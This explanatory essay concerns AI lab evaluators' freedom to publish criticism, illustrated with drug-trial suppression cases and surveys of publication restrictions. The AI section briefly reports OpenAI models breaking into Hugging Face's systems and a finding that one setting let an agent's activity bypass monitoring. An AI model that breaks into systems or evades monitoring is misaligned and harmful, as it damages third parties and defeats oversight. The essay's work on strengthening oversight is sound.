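# Protecting the freedom of overseers to publish criticism of the AI lab they oversee

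## What is an overseer's freedom to publish, and why does it matter?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI systems and hold most of the evidence about how safe those systems are. An overseer is anyone whose task is to check a company's safety: an outside testing organisation, a government institute, a member of a board or safety committee, or a safety researcher on the company's own staff. Freedom to publish means that an overseer can make findings public, including unfavourable ones, without the company's consent and without losing a job, money or access for doing so.

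Hardly any overseer is fully free to publish, because each needs something that the company controls. In medical research, a company that pays for a study or grants the access it needs is called the sponsor. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the leading AI developers, as sponsors, largely decide what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public sees.

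### What each overseer needs from the company

Outside evaluators are organisations independent of the company that test its models or review its safety practices. METR, a non-profit, and Apollo Research are two of the better known. They probably depend on the company more for access than for money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and promises that payment never depends on the result (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). Some assessors decline the payment, but they all need access, since only the company can supply an unreleased model, its internal logs or time with the engineer who built the monitoring system.

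Companies still largely decide how much access to grant. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to host "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors that November, but judged that they fell short of the pledge. An assessor offered less than the pledge can complain or decline the offer, but if it declines, it sees nothing. Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), warned that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

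Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are publicly funded, so no company can cut their budgets. But to test models before release, they need developers to give them access while the models are still secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that both institutes have done such testing and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

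Members of boards and safety committees have formal authority but depend on management for information. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. A company director also normally owes the company a duty of confidentiality that comes with the office, regardless of any separate contract.

Internal safety researchers usually know the most and have the most to lose. They could lose their salary, their shares in the company, and the computers and models they need for their work. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their checks, or to sign off early so that a release can go ahead on time.

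### Reporting inside, reporting to an authority, and publishing

Discussions of "speaking up" tend to run together three freedoms that an overseer can have separately.

An overseer may be free to report a problem internally to a manager, a senior safety officer or the board. This is often the quickest way to get the problem fixed, and it keeps confidential information inside the company. It works badly when the report would delay the recipient's own launch.

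An overseer may be free to report to an authority, such as a regulator or a court. The authority may be able to demand documents and order changes, but the public may still learn nothing. Whistleblower laws often cover these reports. They forbid retaliation for "protected disclosures", and whether a report qualifies as one depends on its content and on who receives it.

Published criticism reaches everyone else, including customers, insurers, voters and researchers who might spot a mistake in the overseer's reasoning. Companies also have more reason to limit the freedom to publish than any other freedom an overseer has.

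The three can differ widely, as a dispute in late 2026 shows. Anthropic gave METR deep access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could discuss its findings with Anthropic's staff and state its highest-level conclusions freely in public, but Anthropic redacted parts of the report before publication. The redactions covered a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied that the material was too commercially sensitive to give to the committee, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee therefore received only what was already public.

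Brundage and colleagues think that much of the evidence should stay confidential even when the conclusions are published, and point to industries where auditors read private records and publish a verdict that outsiders can trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that such auditing requires agreed methods, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. The verdict alone may be enough where a clear standard exists, for instance on who may copy a model's files. Cotra seems to be right about the larger risks, and the Anthropic case supports the point because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they cannot examine it.

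Reformers disagree about how much of an evaluation should be made public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators publish detailed reports, with supporting evidence, at least every quarter. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full report to the company and an oversight body, and also to a regulator or court when the company must correct something. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations.

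### Confidentiality, disparagement and trade secrets

A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, is a contract in which someone promises not to disclose certain information. What an evaluator may publish depends mostly on how the agreement defines that information. If it covers only a model's source code, the evaluator may still write that the model deceived its testers, but not if it covers whatever the evaluator learns during the work. These agreements usually exempt information that has become public through no fault of the person who signed.

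A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise. It can cover opinions as well as facts, including facts that are already public. For example, a former employee who knows of a secret accident might have signed both a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement agreement. The confidentiality agreement forbids revealing the accident. Once the accident is public, that restriction may no longer apply, but the non-disparagement agreement still forbids calling the company careless.

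A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A recipe can be a trade secret, and a method of training an AI model could be one too. The owner does not have to register it, and legal protection lasts as long as the secrecy does. The law can bind people who never signed a confidentiality agreement if they obtain or reveal the secret improperly. A company still has a legitimate reason to make every visiting evaluator sign one, because letting them in without it might weaken the company's claim in court that it took reasonable steps.

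Publishing is awkward when the safety finding is itself the lab's secret, or nearly so. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard even to describe without revealing what the company had asked it to leave out.

### How a sponsor can prevent criticism

A sponsor has several means of keeping criticism out of public view, and some of them require no contract.

- It can insist on an approval clause, a term under which the overseer may publish nothing without the sponsor's consent. The sponsor need not even refuse. A slow answer does much the same work when models change every few months.
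- It can define confidential information so broadly that the overseer's own results fall within it. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 for testers of unreleased models contain both this and an approval clause.
- It can withdraw access or funds, or simply not invite the evaluator back. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a 2026 paper on evaluation infrastructure, notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that this has led to calls for a safe harbour, a promise or law that shields good-faith research from both.
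- It can dismiss an employee, or make the employee's shares conditional on silence. For someone who has taken much of their pay in shares, the second threat can outlast the job.
- It can choose which questions anyone studies. Charnock and colleagues point out that when reviews happen at the developer's discretion, developers may be readier to commission them when they expect a good result.

Dismissing one person can silence others too. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed published a letter to its leadership and claimed that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded the next day that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models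 broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Colleagues who cannot tell which account is right may well keep quiet.

Control over which questions an overseer can investigate is the hardest of these means to detect, because it leaves no censored document. Charnock and colleagues recount that when METR and another organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident from OpenAI's offices, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Such limits, whatever the reason for them, prevent an overseer from publishing findings about what it could not examine.

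Companies have good reasons to withhold some information and to review drafts, but none of these reasons requires a power to suppress a finding because it is embarrassing. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), says that some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR once found that changing a single setting in Anthropic's systems let an AI agent's activity bypass the company's monitoring. Anyone who read about such a flaw before the company fixed it would know how to exploit it. Developers also withhold details of how someone might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons, which no overseer needs to publish. Reviewing a draft also lets a company correct an overseer's mistakes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section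 in Anthropic's Risk Report*, credit Anthropic's comments with improving their method.

### What silence shows: an invented example

The cost of such a power is easiest to see in numbers. The following example is invented.

Suppose 100 AI models are due for release and 20 of them have a serious fault. An overseer examines every model and never reports a fault that is not there. The overseer finds 80% of the faults, which means catching 16 and missing 4. "Silence" means that no criticism is published, either because there is no report or because the criticism was removed from the report.

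If the overseer always publishes its criticism, the public reads 16 critical reports. The other 84 models get none, and 4 of them are faulty. The overseer's silence about a model is then valuable reassurance, because the chance that the model has a serious fault falls from 20% to 4 in 84, or about 5%.

If the companies block three quarters of the critical reports, only 4 of the 16 appear. That leaves 96 models with no published critical report: the 80 sound ones, the 4 whose faults the overseer missed, and the 12 whose faults the overseer found but could not publish. The chance that one of these models is faulty is 16 in 96, or about 17%, so a reader who started at 20% learns very little from the absence of a report.

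The general rule is short. Let *p* be the chance of a fault beforehand, and *q* the chance that an existing fault leads to published criticism. After silence, the chance of a fault is

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

Blocking three quarters of the reports cuts *q* from 0.8 to 0.2. A skilled overseer under this veto is therefore as useful to the public as a poor one who finds a fifth of all faults and publishes freely. If the companies block every report, *q* is zero and the public learns nothing from the overseer's silence.

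Companies sometimes block a report but repair the fault anyway, which a defender of private reporting could cite in its favor. When this happens, the public is safer than the 17% suggests, but the public cannot tell which companies made the repair.

The same ignorance hurts honest companies. If a company holds a veto it would never use, outsiders cannot know that. If they think it equally likely that the company blocks nothing and that it blocks three quarters of critical reports, *q* is 0.5 for them, and silence leaves their estimate at about 11%. The honest company has paid for the inspection and passed it, but gets less than half the credibility that the same result would have earned without the veto. Brundage and colleagues warn of the result, in which careful developers pay for safety while careless ones make similar claims at lower cost.

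A record of tolerating criticism can recover some of the loss. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, the company had the right to veto their review. They disclosed this and said that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions. Readers still could not know how Anthropic would have treated a harsher review. A few weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) provided some evidence. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, and it published that disagreement while Anthropic held redaction rights. If cases like this persuade outsiders that a company blocks only a quarter of critical reports, silence should lower their estimate of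 the chance of a fault to about 9%, still nearly twice the figure for a company with no veto.

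## How did drug companies block the publication of unfavourable trials?

Between 1990 and 2000, three university researchers in North America had disputes with drug companies over unfavourable trial results. Betty Dong had signed a clause requiring the sponsor's approval to publish, which held up her paper for more than two years. Nancy Olivieri faced repeated threats of legal action, although the contract for the disputed trial gave the sponsor no power over publication. James Kahn had a strong claim to a right to publish, but the sponsor did not give him the full data. All three eventually published, but the delays and personal consequences varied widely.

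### Betty Dong and Synthroid

Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little. It dominated a market worth $600 million a year, helped by its maker's claim that rival versions were not equivalent. In 1987 the maker, Flint Laboratories, approached Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), about testing that claim. She must have looked like a safe choice, because the year before she had published measurements that favoured Synthroid. Both sides expected the new study to favour it too, according to *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA).

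The contract Dong signed in May 1988 made her data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. UCSF's rules did not let a sponsor require its consent for publication. They gave the sponsor 30 days to comment on a draft, and 60 more if it wanted to file a patent. But the university did not generally require central review of such contracts until 1993, and Dong assumed the clause was routine. University lawyers later reassured her that contracts like hers had never prevented publication.

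Dong, Hauck and colleagues (1997) gave 22 women with underactive thyroids four products, each for six weeks and in random order: Synthroid, one rival brand and two generics. They compared how much of the hormone reached the blood, and how fast. Under the general criteria of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), two products count as equivalent if the ratio between their measurements, including its margin of statistical error, lies between 0.8 and 1.25. Every pair passed, within a range of 0.95 to 1.07. The researchers concluded that most patients could use any of the four.

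Dong sent the results to the sponsor at the end of 1990. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had bought Flint by then, spent the next four years attacking the study. It cited scores of supposed deficiencies, including failures to do things the agreed protocol had never required, and complained to UCSF's chancellor, vice chancellors and several department heads. The university investigated twice and found only minor, easily corrected problems. One department chairman described the company's conduct as harassment.

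JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994 and planned to print it on 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it twelve days beforehand. A new university lawyer had concluded that the contract overrode her right to publish, and UCSF told the researchers it would not defend them if Boots sued. The financial stakes had risen because Boots was negotiating the sale of its drug business, which Germany's BASF bought two months later for $1.4 billion.

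Gilbert Mayor, who had monitored the study for Boots, then published Dong's data with two colleagues in a journal where he was an associate editor. They reached the opposite conclusion and did not acknowledge the people who had done the work. Because the approval clause bound only the researchers, Boots could publish its own interpretation of the data while they could not respond.

The company allowed publication only under outside pressure. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in April 1996. That November, the FDA concluded that Knoll, the BASF subsidiary that now owned Synthroid, had promoted the drug illegally, and noted that Knoll had never disclosed Dong's results. Knoll agreed to stop blocking the paper later that month, and JAMA published it in April 1997 with its content unchanged.

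Rennie puts the whole delay at about seven years. The approval clause directly accounts for only the last 27 months. Before that, Boots had in effect kept the study under open-ended review, with the researchers having to answer each new round of criticism. The researchers had estimated that replacing Synthroid with the other products might save $356 million a year. At that rate, the last 27 months alone cost patients and insurers up to about $800 million, although many patients would not have switched at once. In August 1997 Knoll agreed to pay $135 million to settle more than 60 class actions (Grace, 1997, *Drug company agrees to pay $135 million to Synthroid users*).

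Most of the company's scientific objections were weak, but one had some substance. Mayor and colleagues subtracted the hormone already in each patient's blood before the dose, and after this correction the products no longer looked equivalent. Dong's team thought the correction inappropriate, partly because it produced negative hormone levels. The FDA later adopted a similar correction for levothyroxine tests in healthy volunteers, whose own thyroids make the hormone. Rennie also conceded that individual patients' readings on an important long-term measure differed between products, even though the averages were similar, which might matter to someone changing brands. These were reasons to print a criticism beside the paper, as JAMA did in 1997. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that Knoll used the occasion to apologise for the suppression but still argued that the study was poorly designed.

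### Nancy Olivieri and deferiprone

People with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, need regular transfusions, which cause iron to build up in the body and damage the heart and liver. The standard drug for removing the iron, deferoxamine, is infused under the skin, and many patients find the treatment hard to bear. Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, had promising early results with deferiprone, a drug taken by mouth. She needed more money than public funds would provide, and in 1993 the Canadian manufacturer Apotex agreed to sponsor her trials.

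The fullest account of what followed is *The Olivieri Report* (2001), by three unpaid academics, Jon Thompson, Patricia Baird and Jocelyn Downie. The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) set up their inquiry and had taken Olivieri's side, but the report includes the contract terms, so readers can check the central point themselves. Olivieri signed three contracts with Apotex, on very different terms.

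| Contract | Work covered | Apotex's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | Randomised trial of deferiprone against deferoxamine | Approval clause; findings secret during the contract and for one year afterwards |
| June 1995 | Advice on a short safety trial, mostly abroad | Approval clause, with a promise not to refuse unreasonably; findings secret for three years afterwards |
| October 1995 | Long-term trial of patients already taking deferiprone | None in the contract; the trial protocol let Apotex review drafts but not stop them |

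The 1993 contract conflicted with the trial's scientific protocol, which encouraged the investigators to publish and gave Apotex only a right of review. The hospital's research ethics board had approved the protocol without looking at the contract. Anyone who had checked the contract would probably still have approved it, because University of Toronto policy then allowed sponsors to delay publication for a year.

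In January 1995, six of the 21 patients in the long-term trial had more iron in their livers than Olivieri and her colleagues expected. By August, the number had risen to ten. Early in 1996, Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in many patients, and the chair of the ethics board directed her to tell everyone taking part. Apotex disputed both the finding and the need to mention it. On 20 May, she submitted a revised consent form. Four days later, Apotex ended both Toronto trials, demanded its drug back, and warned Olivieri and her co-investigator, Gideon Koren, that it would take legal action if they disclosed anything without its written consent.

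Michael Spino, an Apotex vice-president, openly gave the reason when he wrote to one of Olivieri's collaborators that the company "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients", because it considered the information wrong. Two years later, while applying for licences to sell the drug, Apotex told regulators that it had ended the trials mainly because Olivieri had broken the protocol. CAUT's inquiry took no position on whether serious breaches had occurred, but did not believe they were why Apotex ended the trials. Apotex had been discussing renewing the randomised trial until days before it ended both trials, and by its own account it found most of the alleged breaches afterwards.

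The threats also had no contractual basis. Olivieri had found the problem in the long-term trial, and the October 1995 contract expressly replaced any earlier agreement about that trial's patients. Apotex relied instead on the 1993 contract, which covered different patients. This discrepancy seems to have played no part in the dispute at the time. The hospital did not obtain a written legal opinion until October 1997, and that opinion covered only the 1993 contract. A former law dean later advised the inquiry that even this contract was void to the extent that it stopped a doctor from telling patients about a significant risk.

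In February 1997 Olivieri identified a second danger, that deferiprone might worsen liver scarring. Apotex sent more warnings, but she told her patients and the regulator anyway, and withdrew the drug. On legal advice she also withdrew a talk about both risks from a conference in Malta. She put it back on the programme after learning that Koren and an Apotex employee were to present data from the same trials as evidence that the drug was safe and effective. By then Apotex had given Koren a research grant of about $250,000, and he had not disclosed where it came from.

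So the threats did less than the company intended. Olivieri published short reports in December 1996 and a full paper in August 1998. After the trials ended, she continued to supply the drug only to patients who knew about the first risk. But the threats made her careful about whom she spoke to. In the spring of 1997, when Rennie was writing about suppressed research and asked about her case, she declined to talk to him on her lawyer's advice.

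Later evidence weakened Apotex's objection to the first finding. A separate group in England reported in 1996 that long-term treatment with deferiprone alone kept iron at a safe level in only a minority of patients. Apotex's own expert panel urged it to restart the Toronto trials so that researchers could establish who benefited. There was better support for the company's belief that the drug helped some people. European regulators granted a restricted licence in 1999, and the FDA approved deferiprone in 2011 for patients whose existing treatment was not working well enough. Researchers still disagree about the liver damage. Whether Olivieri was right to warn her patients does not depend on how these disputes are resolved. The inquiry pointed out that an investigator with reasonable grounds to suspect a risk has to tell the people in the trial, even while scientists disagree about it, because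 participants cannot otherwise give informed consent.

### Two reviews of the Olivieri case

The dispute became public in August 1998, and in September the hospital's board appointed Arnold Naimark, a former president of the University of Manitoba, to review it. Olivieri and her supporters declined to take part. They objected that the board had chosen the reviewer by itself, and Olivieri pointed out that Apotex had donated to Naimark's university while he was president.

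When Naimark reported in December 1998, he criticised the hospital's loose controls over research contracts. His most damaging finding was against Olivieri, who he said had been slow to report the liver risk to the ethics board. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Drug Trials Controversy* quotes him as saying that this duty "supersedes all other obligations". The board referred her conduct to the hospital's disciplinary committee the day he reported.

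Whether Olivieri had failed in that duty depended on whether the patients were still in a trial in early 1997. Naimark thought they were, because in his view Apotex had withdrawn only its sponsorship. CAUT's inquiry concluded that the trials themselves had ended in May 1996. From then on, patients had received deferiprone under a government programme for emergency access to unlicensed drugs, and the ethics board had no authority over that programme. Olivieri had to report to her patients, to Apotex and to the regulator, and she had done so.

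The inquiry had better evidence than Naimark. It had Olivieri's papers, which Naimark lacked because she had stayed away from his review, and these included a written notice to the ethics board that the trials were over. Naimark and his two associates acknowledged in a reply to the inquiry that they had not known about the contract of October 1995, although Apotex had promised them all the relevant correspondence. They had also relied on testimony from Koren. Naimark could not have known in 1998 that Koren would later admit to writing anonymous letters attacking Olivieri and her supporters, which he did only after months of denial, when DNA evidence identified him.

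In their reply, Naimark and his associates maintained that the trials had continued for another year. But *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2002) points out that Naimark's group could no longer produce conclusive evidence that Olivieri had owed the ethics board a report. Thompson and colleagues were defending their own work, so the decisions of other bodies are stronger evidence. In December 2001 the Ontario medical college, with the help of an independent panel of specialists, rejected the hospital's complaints about her treatment of patients and her handling of the liver risk. The university's dean of medicine dismissed similar complaints a few weeks later.

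Olivieri's legal troubles lasted much longer. She and Apotex had sued each other for defamation, and in a 2004 settlement she agreed not to disparage the company or deferiprone. In November 2008 a court ordered Apotex to honour the settlement, which included paying her $800,000. According to CAUT's *Apotex vs Olivieri*, the company sued her again, claiming that she had broken her promise, which she denied. The settlement thus limited what she could say more broadly than her research contracts had, since those covered only information from the trials, and for a few years at most.

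### James Kahn and Remune

Remune was a disabled form of HIV. Its maker, the Immune Response Corporation, hoped that small doses would prompt infected people's immune systems to fight the virus harder. In 1995 it recruited Kahn, an AIDS researcher at UCSF, to chair a trial and Stephen Lagakos of Harvard to be its statistician. The trial enrolled 2,527 patients at 77 American medical centres. Half received Remune and half a placebo, in most cases on top of their usual drugs. In May 1999 an independent monitoring board found no sign that Remune slowed the disease or prevented deaths, and the study's leaders stopped the trial five months early (UCSF, 2000).

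Kahn's contractual position was much stronger than Dong's had been. The university's lawyer maintained that the research agreement, the protocol and the site agreement all gave the study team the right to publish. The company could review a draft to check for proprietary information. But Immune Response held the complete data from the 77 centres, which gave it bargaining power. In January 2000, more than four years after the original agreements, it set conditions for sharing the data. *Company, Researchers Battle Over Data Access* (Morton, 2000) reports that the company wanted written approval of "the content, analysis, results and discussion" of any paper, approval of any further analysis, and a one-year limit on the researchers' access.

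The researchers refused and wrote their paper from the data prepared for the monitoring board, which they estimated included 95% of the cases in which the disease had got worse. They published the main finding nearly intact, but because the company controlled the data, they did not have the results of the patients' final visits, which might have shown more about side effects and about how well other HIV drugs were working.

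The drug company could have withheld much more. Kahn and Lagakos were able to publish because they already had most of what they needed when the relationship broke down. An outside evaluator who tests an AI model on the AI company's computers may be left with only notes, and a right to publish is of little use without the evidence.

Immune Response received the manuscript on 4 July 2000 and sent comments on 8 August. On 23 August the researchers returned a revised version that included some of the company's suggestions. On 1 September the company began arbitration, a private and legally binding alternative to a lawsuit, to stop the paper. It also demanded $7 million to $10 million from Kahn and the university for the harm that publication would do. JAMA still published the paper on 1 November, about 18 months after the trial ended.

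The company made three main arguments. It said that the agreement entitled Kahn only to the data from his own centre, and that results from the other centres were confidential. BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news* records that the company also said the investigators at all the centres should have had a chance to review the paper and agree on it. According to UCSF's *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000), however, Kahn had repeatedly asked the company for the investigators' names and addresses so that he could send them the draft, and it had refused.

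Immune Response's scientific argument concerned 250 patients who had given blood more often than the rest. The company claimed that Remune had reduced the amount of virus in this group's blood, and that the patients on the drug did better at weeks 36, 48, 60, 84, 96 and 120. It called the omission of this analysis scientific misconduct, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Disputes with Investigators over Publication of Clinical Trial Data* (2001). Kahn and Lagakos had reported on the same 250 patients, using the method that the protocol laid down in advance, and had found no significant difference. They objected to choosing time points after seeing the data. If a drug does nothing, and a researcher makes ten independent comparisons that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Repeated readings from the same patients are not independent, so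 the figure for Remune would have been different, but picking out the favourable readings afterwards would still make a false alarm more likely.

Some outsiders still thought the paper should have included the company's figure. Alexandra Levine, of the University of Southern California, asked why readers could not have full access to the data. She had a point, since the authors could have printed the figure and explained why they distrusted it. But printing it would not have met the company's demand to approve the whole paper.

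Later evidence on Remune's effect on the virus was mixed. In June 2001 the monitors of a Spanish trial of 243 patients reported disappointing results, and Remune's development partner, Agouron, decided to stop work on the drug, according to company statements collected in NATAP's *Remune Development Stopped* (2001). A further analysis of the same trial then reversed the result and found less virus in treated patients, Huggett reported for the trade publication *BioWorld*. Even if that effect was real, it would not change Kahn's finding that patients on Remune fell ill and died at about the same rate as those on a placebo.

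Immune Response dropped its demand for money in September 2001, according to BioCentury's *Immune Response drops UCSF suit* (2001). It later paid nearly $10 million to settle shareholders' claims that it had misrepresented how well its drug worked, as Law360's *Immune Response Settles Shareholder Suits* reports.

### How much did the universities' support matter?

UCSF was the university in both the Synthroid and the Remune disputes. In 1995 it told Dong's team that they would be on their own, and the paper was not published as planned. In 2000 it defended Kahn and filed a counterclaim for the missing data, and the paper came out on time. Courage alone does not explain the difference, because Kahn's contracts supported him, while Dong had signed her rights away, and UCSF had suffered five years earlier for giving in.

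In 1995, UCSF could instead have asked a judge to rule on whether the approval clause was enforceable, given that it contradicted the university's own rules and the purpose of the research. Rennie thought that UCSF should have backed publication, and doubted that Boots would then have sued, if only because of the bad publicity. The Remune case suggests that he was a little too hopeful. Immune Response demanded millions from a researcher with a much better contract than Dong's, and its share price fell by almost a quarter when the dispute became public. A university that promises support may therefore have to pay for lawyers.

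Olivieri was able to publish without much help from her institutions, but she did have help against Apotex. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual fund that defends doctors, paid for her lawyers in the first two years. Their job was to keep her out of legal danger, so they advised her to withdraw the Malta talk. Lawyers acting for an individual often recommend silence because it is usually safest for the client. The hospital and the university had wider reasons to want the findings made public, and the money to defend them, but neither did anything effective for more than two years.

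The university and the hospital both had reasons to be reluctant to confront Apotex, though it is hard to say how much these affected their decisions. The university had been discussing a donation from Apotex since 1991, and in the spring of 1998 the two agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals. The next year, at Apotex's request, the university's president wrote to the prime minister to argue against a change in drug patent rules that would have hurt the company. He later apologised. The hospital had been quarrelling with Olivieri over the budget and organisation of her clinic since before the trials ended, and some administrators already regarded her as difficult.

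Professional bodies can have the same problem. When members of the American Thyroid Association met to debate whether to ask Knoll to release Dong's paper, the company was providing more than 60% of the association's commercial sponsorship. The members narrowly voted against asking. Francis Greenspan, the paper's senior author, stayed away from the meeting, partly because the contract forbade him to discuss the study.

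In Toronto, Olivieri received support only after the hospital removed her as head of her programme on 6 January 1999 and ordered her and three colleagues not to discuss their concerns in public. Scientists from abroad, CAUT, the faculty association and the university administration then intervened. Under an agreement signed on 25 January, the hospital restored her authority over her patients' care and research. It also promised to pay her costs and any damages if Apotex sued her over earlier events and her insurer would not cover the case. CAUT's inquiry thought the same promise, made in the summer of 1996, might well have changed the course of the dispute.

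## How common were publication restrictions in drug research, and did reforms remove them?

The Synthroid, deferiprone and Remune disputes cannot show how often drug companies had power over publication, because researchers who gave in quietly left no dispute to study. Later researchers measured this by asking universities which terms they accepted and by reading the trial protocols that ethics committees keep on file. Most industry trials gave the company some power over publication. Reforms did more to expose missing results than to remove these restrictions, which had barely changed by 2013 in Denmark, where the evidence covers the longest period.

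### The journal editors' rule of 2001

In September 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which includes the editors of JAMA, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published a joint editorial, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*. The editors cited Kahn's Remune paper among recent examples of trouble with sponsors and suspected that many more cases went unreported. They announced that they would not review or publish studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They would still allow sponsors a review period, for example 30 to 60 days, to apply for patents. Authors had to describe the sponsor's role, and many of the journals would ask the responsible author to sign a statement that he or she had seen the data and controlled the decision to publish.

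The rule does little for a researcher whose sponsor has already blocked publication, because journals can apply it only to papers they receive. Its effect should come earlier, when the company and the university sign the contract, before either knows the trial's result. A company that hopes to publish a good result in a leading journal has to give up its veto then, so it can't use one to block a bad result later.

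This depends on editors finding out what the contract allows. The editorial was firm, but the formal requirements published with it only encouraged editors to look at contracts, and allowed them to decide case by case whether to reject a paper.

The editors had good reason to act together, because a rule shared by the leading journals would apply wherever a company took its trial. A university that refused poor terms alone would lose the trial. Companies were moving trials from universities to contract research organisations, private firms that run trials for a fee. By 2000 these firms received 60% of the industry's research grants in the United States. According to ICMJE, researchers accepted poor terms because they knew the sponsor would otherwise find someone else.

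### What universities agreed to

Kevin Schulman and colleagues at Duke University made the first large survey of trial contracts after the rule appeared. Between November 2001 and January 2002, they interviewed officials at 108 of the 122 American medical schools about their contracts for multicentre trials. Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers' Independence* reports that, at the median school, only 1% of contracts ensured that authors could see all the trial data. About 40% dealt with editorial control of the paper, and fewer than 1% guaranteed publication. When schools coordinated a whole trial, half of their contracts ensured access to all the data.

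Most contracts did let researchers see the data from their own centre. Robert Califf, the study's senior author, thought this inadequate, because one centre rarely has enough patients to support a conclusion. Immune Response had tried to impose the same limit on Kahn.

The survey came too early to test the editors' rule, because schools had signed most of the previous year's contracts (about 100 at the median school) before the rule existed. The low scores also make the researchers' position look a little worse than it was, since a contract with no guarantee of publication may not contain an approval clause. But Schulman thought the problem was bargaining power. He told reporters that universities felt "almost powerless in these contracts", according to KFF Health News' *Researchers Say They Have Little Input in Studies Sponsored by Drug Companies*.

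A university can refuse to sign any contract with an approval clause. Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert asked medical schools about this in 2004, and administrators at 107 of the 122 schools replied. About 85% would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish the results. *Drug trial agreements called into question* (Croasdale, 2005) reported that the administrators were much more willing to allow other forms of influence. Half would let the sponsor write the first draft, and about a quarter would let it insert its own statistical analysis.

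These bans probably protected some researchers, but the survey cannot show how many, because it recorded what administrators said they would refuse, not what their universities had signed. UCSF's ban had not helped Dong, because nobody at the university had to check her contract. A ban therefore needs an office that reads every agreement, especially since many clinical researchers in a similar survey were willing to give sponsors considerable control. University bans also don't cover trials that companies move to private firms.

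### What the trial protocols allowed

A trial protocol is the detailed plan that an ethics committee approves before a trial begins, and it often includes the rules on publication. Researchers who read protocols can often see these rules for themselves instead of relying on an administrator's account of what the university accepts.

*Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined 44 protocols that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. Of these, 22 gave the company ownership of the data or required its approval of the manuscript, and another 18 contained other constraints. None of the published trial reports mentioned these constraints. The protocols also let companies delay publication by demanding new analyses when the company's results disagreed with the researchers', saying there was no money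 for those analyses, or waiting for a patent. Boots had delayed Dong's paper by similar means.

The team then looked at 44 protocols from 2004, three years after the editors' rule, and found similar constraints. The constraints may have been worse in both periods than the protocols showed, because some protocols referred to separate publication agreements that the ethics committees had never received.

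Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined a much larger sample, 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement on publication, and 393 of the 456 (86%) gave the company a right to block a manuscript or at least to review it. The researchers counted the two rights together because the wording was often too ambiguous to separate them reliably. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these agreements that explicitly contained a veto.

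In *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) used freedom of information requests to obtain the documents of 42 trials that Danish committees had approved after the reforms, in late 2012 and early 2013. Companies were the main or only sponsors of 32. The researchers' right to publish was constrained in 29 of those 32 trials and unclear in the other three.

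| Country and years of approval | Protocols | Some constraint on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1994–95 | 44 | 40 (91%) |
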